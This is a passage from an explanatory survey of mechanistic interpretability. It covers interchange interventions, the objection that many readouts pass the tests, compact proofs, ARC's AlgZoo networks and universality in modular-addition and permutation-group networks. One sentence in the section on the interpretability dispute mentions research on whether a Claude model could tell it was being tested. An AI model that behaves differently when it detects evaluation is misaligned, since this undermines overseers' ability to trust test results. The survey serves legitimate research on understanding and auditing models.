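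On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so the answer is yes. On (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs. Researchers run the network on both inputs, then copy the activations of the first pair's two neurons from the second run into the first. The same swap in the algorithm changes the first variable to "different" and leaves the other at "same", so the answer becomes no. The network passes if its output also becomes no. Researchers repeat this for many inputs and every variable, and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

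In trained networks, the variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, they found a match only after rotating the layer, which describes its activations along new axes that each mix many neurons. In practice, a search program adjusts such a map from activations to variables until the swaps agree as often as possible. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. That also requires a condition that assigns each variable its own part of the network.

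### The identifiability objection

The most serious objection to these tests is that too many readouts pass them. It has three premises:

1. Two readouts conflict if they name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.
2. Researchers accept a readout because it passes the tests.
3. Conflicting readouts of one network can all pass with perfect scores.

If these are all true, passing the tests does not show that a readout is the right one. In statistical terms, readouts would not be identifiable, meaning that the data would not determine a single one.

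Méloux and colleagues showed that the tests can be very poor at distinguishing one algorithm from another. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether the first input is 1 but not the second, or the second but not the first.

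Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they looked for ways of assigning logic gates to neurons that fitted the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where every swap would agree with the algorithm. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

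The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based readouts rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but adding more gates beyond that didn't reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

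Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the maps. If a map from activations to variables may be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- the possible inputs form a countable set;
- no layer loses information about the input;
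- every layer can still lead to every output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions show why most clearly. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from it, then choose activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The computation attributed to the network then happens in the map.

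Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. With a flexible non-linear map, language models with random weights agreed with the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps. With linear maps, agreement rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues concede that they have no principled argument for allowing only linear maps, although this result seems to favor doing so.

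Linear maps can also mislead, as the idle gender neuron shows. Suppose the same layer has a number direction, along which negative values make the model choose "is" and positive values make it choose "are". Two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, both have the value −0.5 in this direction. A linear map can define a single variable along the diagonal between this direction and the idle neuron. Copying that variable from the woman's sentence into the man's raises the number and gender values by 1 each. The number value goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model chooses "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

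*Parasite Features* reports the same problem in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model has a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions in which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. When Sutter and colleagues removed those dimensions, accuracy was still 98.8%, so the model can hardly have relied on them to add. The swap test is more demanding than ablation, but here only ablation revealed the problem.

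### Replies to the objection

One reply is that there need not be a single right readout. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several readouts. Redundancy may also partly explain the 85 circuits, since a network can contain more than one working route to an answer. This reply is reasonable for many purposes, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm.

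Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but deny that it is fatal. They argue that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms, but that few of these implementations explain anything. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map, which a contrived map is unlikely to do.

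When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their map on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem, so test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

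A third response is to tighten the tests by requiring a readout to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. Preferring the simplest readout would not be enough, because in their experiments that did not narrow the candidates to one either.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, which put few constraints on a readout. Fewer readouts fit when networks learned several gates, which suggests that richer tasks rule more out. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why. Controllers raise a related difficulty, since two of them can agree on every state they visit and differ elsewhere. The objection is therefore strongest against a readout that rests on one score from one kind of test, and weaker against the Fourier readout of modular addition, which rests on several kinds of evidence and thousands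 of inputs.

### Using transfer learning to tell algorithms apart

*Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) proposes measuring how quickly a network learns related tasks, rather than looking for parts. This assumes that a small change to the network's present algorithm is easier to learn than a large one.

Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2. A network could do this by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling. The algorithm that doubles first needs one change to compute 4x + 2 (a new multiplier) and two to compute 4x + 4. The algorithm that adds first needs one change to compute 4x + 4, which equals 4(x + 1), and two to compute 4x + 2. They retrained each network on six such pairs of tasks and attributed an algorithm to it if the results for at least five pairs favored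 that algorithm. By this rule, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first, and 33 were left unclassified.

If every pair were a coin toss, about 22% of networks would get a verdict, so 67% is far too many to be luck. But the six pairs are very similar, and a network that leans one way on 4x + 2 and 4x + 4 will probably do the same on 8x + 2 and 8x + 8. The result is therefore good evidence that many networks have a stable leaning, but weaker evidence that an algorithm causes it.

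Other methods barely detected the difference. Linear probes recovered both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from all three hidden layers in every group of networks, as expected, because both are linear functions of the input. Comparisons of activations and weights did little better. In two further experiments, with networks that classified images of shapes, most of the networks also fell into two groups that the standard methods could not reliably separate.

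Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a dilemma. If the parts of a network determine its algorithm, there is no independent reason to trust the results of transfer learning. If transfer learning determines it, a network can run an algorithm without having parts that correspond to the steps. They illustrate this with a tiny hand-built network whose parts plainly double x and then add 2. The transfer test gives that answer with one learning rule and the opposite answer with another, although the network starts with the same weights. This suggests that the test measures how a network will change under further training. Geiger and colleagues say an explanation should predict this, among other things, but it is not the same as what the network computes now.

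### Compact proofs

Researchers can also judge a readout by what it helps them prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the network, and each extra number in the sequence would multiply the number of sequences to check by 64.

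In the proposed readout, the attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention scores that depends on position left average accuracy at 99.93%.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to shorten the proof in stages. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, a network must be right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences built from its largest number, its last number and one other. Checking only these simpler sequences takes far less work. To shorten the proof further, they replaced parts of the network with the readout's simplified description and assumed that whatever the description left out caused the largest possible error.

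| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the simplified description | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show that a better readout doubles the accuracy a proof can guarantee, for about the same work. The improved proof uses the fact that some parts of the network barely vary with one of their inputs, and it treats each such part's average separately from its small variation. The guarantee also tended to be tighter when the readout described the network more faithfully. The readout treats attention as depending only on a number's size, which is closer to the truth in some of the 151 networks than in others. Among proofs of the same length, those for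 the networks it fitted better tended to give tighter guarantees, though the relationship was loose.

A readout scores well if it shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee, or strengthens the guarantee without lengthening the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. The method should also discourage contrived maps, since a proof that relied on one would have to include everything the map computes.

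The method's weakness is that it can greatly overestimate error. Gross and colleagues separately approximated the four matrices whose product gives most of the attention scores. The individual errors were small, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. One option they suggest is to settle for an argument about the typical case.

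### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has taken up that option. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC holds that explaining a trained network amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Such an estimate is deduced from the network's weights and structure, whereas sampling runs the network on random inputs and counts the errors. A mechanistic estimate need not be a proof, and it can be very crude. For example, if a network chooses among ten answers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, even before anyone has examined its weights.

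ARC has two ways of grading estimates, and in the practical one it compares their average squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Each check of the weights that the explanation relies on adds surprise. A result with a one-in-two chance adds one bit, and one with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. Any gap between the estimated and real accuracy adds more. ARC says an explanation gives full understanding when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, which is roughly how unusual training made the weights. That number cannot exceed the bits needed to write down the weights,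 so a huge list of separately checked cases does not qualify.

#### Ten parameters

ARC has spent most of its effort on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to output the position of the smaller one. It has two weights from the input to the hidden neurons, four between the hidden neurons, and four from them to the output scores. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs.

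An idealised version that ARC built by hand shows how it works. At each step, one neuron adds the current input and the other subtracts it. At the second step, each neuron also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. Any negative total becomes zero. The neurons end up holding max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step, and 2 and 0 after the second. The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the second position's score is −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds the 3.

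The trained network only approximates this. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Since the neurons only add, subtract and cut off negative values, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive coefficients a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, the sign of Δ is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, so a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal there. In the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The inputs that the network gets wrong form two thin slivers beside the line. These slivers cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

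The surprise adds up as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of a₀ and a₁, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training had to do, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The estimate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise. But the method amounts to checking every wedge, and the number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it cannot work for much longer sequences.

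#### Thirty-two parameters and 432

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Although it has only 32 parameters, it has too many regions for ARC to consider a pure case-by-case check adequate. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat many regions together, and produced two estimates that roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less sure than with the first. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

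The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for meaningful quantities in its hidden state and found that neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 1, 4 and 2, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 1 and 4, and neuron 4 takes the values 1, 3 and 0.

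Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest input. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but neuron 6's maximum leaves out the second-to-last input and neuron 1's leaves out the third-to-last. Maxima with one input left out help with this task because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

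This partial readout covers only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that make them hard to describe in the same way, and ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. The descriptions are also approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. The readout might have met a less demanding standard, but these gaps keep it from producing an estimate of the 95.3% figure that is competitive with sampling. ARC has made producing such an estimate an open challenge. Proposed solutions will be judged on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess on one network doesn't count. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

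Published attempts since then have been partial. Keane, posting on the forum LessWrong, sorted the hidden neurons of a second-largest-number network into types such as "comparators" and noted that neuron 7 compares the input with the running maximum. This agrees with ARC's description, though Keane added that it was not the full picture. ARC's approach has had a clearer success on wide networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports mechanistic estimates that beat sampling on these networks. The networks were untrained, so they contained no learned algorithm to explain, and the result does not solve the AlgZoo challenge.

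### The dispute over full understanding

ARC released AlgZoo while researchers were arguing about whether to attempt complete reverse-engineering at all. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published at the end of 2025, explains why the team turned away from it. The paper advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model, probing it or reading its written reasoning, and to design something more elaborate only when these fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a measurable task at the end to check the findings. One example in Nanda's talk was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, where the simple method of pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction worked best.

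Critics doubt that research judged this way would still produce understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that methods which never look inside a model avoid, yet must beat them on the same score. The research that survives is then whatever scored higher, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to planning research around foreseeable uses at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

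ARC complains that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a field that cannot explain a network of 432 parameters is not ready to explain one with billions. The same failure can support the pragmatists, because if specialists who have worked hard on such a small network still cannot account for its accuracy, complete accounts of large models are unlikely to arrive in time to be useful.

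A partial readout is often enough to steer a model or detect a known kind of misbehaviour, and the pragmatists are right to compare it with methods that take less effort. Ruling out a failure that happens once in a billion inputs requires more, since neither sampling nor a handful of successful swaps is likely to reveal it. ARC says that estimating such rare events is one of its main reasons for wanting mechanistic estimates, and expects that even partial success could be useful in practice.

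## Whether one task leads to one algorithm

A readout of one network is worth more if it also describes other networks trained on the same task, because researchers could then study a small network and carry the result over to a larger one. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internals. "Similar" can mean three things here:

- **Same weights.** The networks hold nearly the same numbers in the same places.
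- **Same steps.** The weights differ, but the networks compute the same intermediate variables in the same order.
- **Same abstract scheme.** The steps differ, but they follow one general plan, as two sorting programs may both split a list into parts and sort each part, yet split it differently.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, make a similar distinction between strong universality, where all similarly trained networks contain the same features and circuits, and weak universality, where networks share principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. If only weak universality holds, analyzing one network is not enough to know how another works.

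### Same weights

Two networks can implement the same algorithm with different weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output unchanged.

Independently trained networks differ by much more than such swaps. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers from different random starting points on a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which the current symbol alone sets the odds of the next. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights had almost no similarity. Schiffman then extracted a "core" from each network, a small set of directions in the activations that is necessary and sufficient for the task. Each core had 3 dimensions out of 64. The cores were almost perpendicular to one another, but after a linear change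 of coordinates, the activations within them correlated at about 0.99.

Schiffman also fitted a linear rule to the way each core changes from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a linear rule stretches or rotates things) matched those of the true chain. This is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems, because even a code that only placed the four symbols at the corners of a tetrahedron, of any shape, would give the same eigenvalues.

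### The clock and the pizza

Results on modular addition seemed to refute the claim that networks trained on the same task learn the same steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Others had constant attention, so they could only add the vectors for a and b before passing the sum to the neurons. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first kind added angles, which they named the clock algorithm, and that the second used a different algorithm, which they named the pizza.

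The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre towards 7, and the midpoint of 3 and 11 lies halfway from the centre towards 1. Both pairs add up to 14, which wraps round to 2, and the midpoint of every pair with that answer lies on the line through 7 and 1. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc. The network finds the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle, which gives 2 for both 7 and 1.

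Neurons can do the doubling without multiplying anything that depends on a by anything that depends on b. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two neurons are enough for an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With w = 2πk/59 for a circle of frequency k, the two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

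The extra factor in the pizza algorithm's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor is a weakness because numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, which has no direction. On a clock face, 4 + 10 and 5 + 11 have different answers but the same midpoint. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but it has near ones, and a network can compensate for these by using more circles with other frequencies.

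Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to tell the networks apart. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. The reduced network's accuracy also fell to zero at particular values of a − b. They also used two measures that work on intact networks. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the score responds to the same small changes in a's vector and in b's. It should be nearly perfect if the network starts by adding the two vectors. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends strongly on a − b, as it does in a pizza network.

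| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues varied an attention rate, α, from 0 to 1 by replacing each attention pattern M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a constant pattern of ones. As α rose, the trained networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock. Wider networks switched at a higher α, which they attribute to width increasing the neurons' capacity more than attention's. Some networks may also use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

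These comparisons leave out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind those shapes for later study.

### Whether they are two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that ordinary attention produces a different algorithm. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In the first layer, each neuron's total input is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends on only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates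 of the pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the group depends on four quantities, and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock requires a single circle at this stage, with each pair at the angle of its sum, and neither case produces one.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both networks had the disc shape of the pizza algorithm, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention. Only networks that received the two vectors side by side, instead of added or passed through attention, formed a torus. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

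This is strong evidence about what enters the neurons, and it removes the best-known counterexample to universality. It doesn't show that the networks are identical, because it doesn't explain the differences in gradients and scores that Zhong and colleagues measured. It may also fill a gap in the analysis by Nanda and colleagues, who had traced the products of a-terms and b-terms to attention for only two of the five key frequencies. A pizza-like step would let neurons compute the products for the other three from a plain sum.

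### Groups beyond addition

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S<sub>5</sub>, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order in which they are combined matters. Networks trained on S<sub>5</sub> receive two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as applying both in sequence.

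Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks use an algorithm they call group composition via representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of the group, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output layer scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c.

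The trace is largest when c = ab, because the two matrices then cancel and leave the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case. Apart from a representation that records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, networks trained on S<sub>5</sub> most often learn the standard representation, which has 4 × 4 matrices. Its trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2.

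In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of these two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But that part made up only 11% of the variation in the relevant neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out in general how the neurons multiply matrices. Their evidence for universality was mixed. Every network they examined fitted the algorithm, but across 50 runs on S<sub>5</sub> the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many.

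#### One kind of network, two readings

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron's input from a rearrangement takes only a few distinct values, and that these values sort the rearrangements into cosets. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

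A neuron can test whether ab moves object 1 to place 5 by adding two contributions. The rearrangement applied first contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it sends object 1. The one applied second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place it empties into place 5. The contributions cancel exactly when the first rearrangement sends object 1 to the place that the second empties into place 5, so a nonzero total means that ab does not move object 1 to place 5. The neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed detects those cases. The 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any rearrangement.

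The two readings predict much the same scores, so both fit the network's. When c is undone after ab, the objects that stay in place are the ones that ab and c send to the same place. The trace of the standard representation is the number of these objects minus one, and is therefore a count of shared cosets minus one. Finding traces in the scores could not, then, show that the network had multiplied matrices.

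Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that could distinguish the readings. They found no sign of the matrices in the weights, except for the even-or-odd representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also replaced the neurons' cut-off at zero with an absolute value, which should help a coset neuron because it would then respond to negative totals too. The average loss across 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions left it at 100%, again as the coset reading predicts.

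#### A unified account

These interventions did not settle which reading was correct. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network where they knew the coset reading could not be correct, and got results in the same direction. In their view, both readings described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together.

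Wu and colleagues start from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only shuffle. For the standard representation of S<sub>5</sub>, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix shuffles them exactly as the corresponding permutation shuffles the five objects. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. Input weights of this form are built from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that weights with both properties must have this form.

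The account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size, a result that had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. The other representation's smallest set has ten vectors, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

Wu and colleagues then tested the readings with compact proofs, the method that Gross and colleagues had used to judge a reading by the accuracy it can guarantee. They trained 100 networks on S<sub>5</sub>. The coset reading gave no accuracy guarantee for any of them. The unified reading guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and the check took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every input. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, many of which did not match its description. Some, for example, lacked neurons for some pairs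 of vectors.

The proofs are the best evidence in this dispute, because a wrong description is unlikely to yield a guarantee close to the true accuracy. A failed proof is weaker evidence, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because their way of turning the coset reading into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The split between the 100 networks matters as much for universality as the successes do, since all of them had both of the properties reported earlier but only about half were shown to follow the same steps.

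### A common scheme

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for an abstract scheme that different networks share. They model this scheme on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, one can work modulo 7, where the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, and modulo 13, where it is 11 + 12 = 23, or 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers with that remainder. The only number below 91 in both cosets is 10, so the answer is 10.

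McCracken and colleagues expected to find this in networks whose modulus has factors. Those networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one, alongside others that didn't divide it, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. A prime modulus, such as 59 or 113, has no factors to use. Their explanation is that networks use approximate cosets. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 takes the same value at numbers six apart, because six steps make one full turn. With modulus 67, six steps make 66/67 of a turn, so numbers six apart get nearly the same value. A neuron tuned to this wave responds to a family of near-equivalent numbers that includes the answer. Neurons of other frequencies respond to other families, and the right answer is the number common to all these families.

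The theorem behind this scheme says how many frequencies are needed. If a network picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer outscores every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.6. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with n, as did the number in trained networks.

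The scheme covers the clock, the pizza and simpler networks of up to four layers without attention. The one unexplained exception is the number of frequencies. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about n/2 frequencies, and adding an embedding or another layer cuts this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, which would extend the scheme to the S<sub>5</sub> results, but they tested only modular addition. Agreement at this level is also less informative, because the scheme rules out a lookup table but a researcher could not use it to predict what will happen when a particular neuron is removed.

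### Multiplication as addition

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reported that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime use all frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traces this apparent exception to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm:

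| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding their logarithms, 4 and 5, which gives 9. The logarithms return to 0 after 5, so 9 becomes 3, the logarithm of 6. This is correct because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. A network can therefore place the numbers on a circle in the order of the table, 60 degrees apart, and add angles as before. With one frequency, the answer 6 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.5, 3 and 5 score −0.5, and 1 scores −1.

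Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no dominant frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons were each tuned to one. The same pattern appeared for ten primes, and in about 80% of runs modulo 113.

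This evidence is less secure than the evidence for the addition readout because it consists of patterns in weights and activations, without ablations. But it does show that two networks can easily seem to use different algorithms because a researcher has described one of them in unsuitable coordinates.

### Comparing networks without a readout

Researchers can also test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then measure how closely two networks resemble each other by how well a linear map converts one's activations into the other's. A pair scores close to 1 if a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other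 network, and 0 if it always resembles its own variants more.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with one another. Different algorithms that relied on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with algorithms that relied on counting, so the score seems to reflect broad schemes as well as exact steps. They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits, but the agreement is not fully independent, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide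 which parts they could safely alter.

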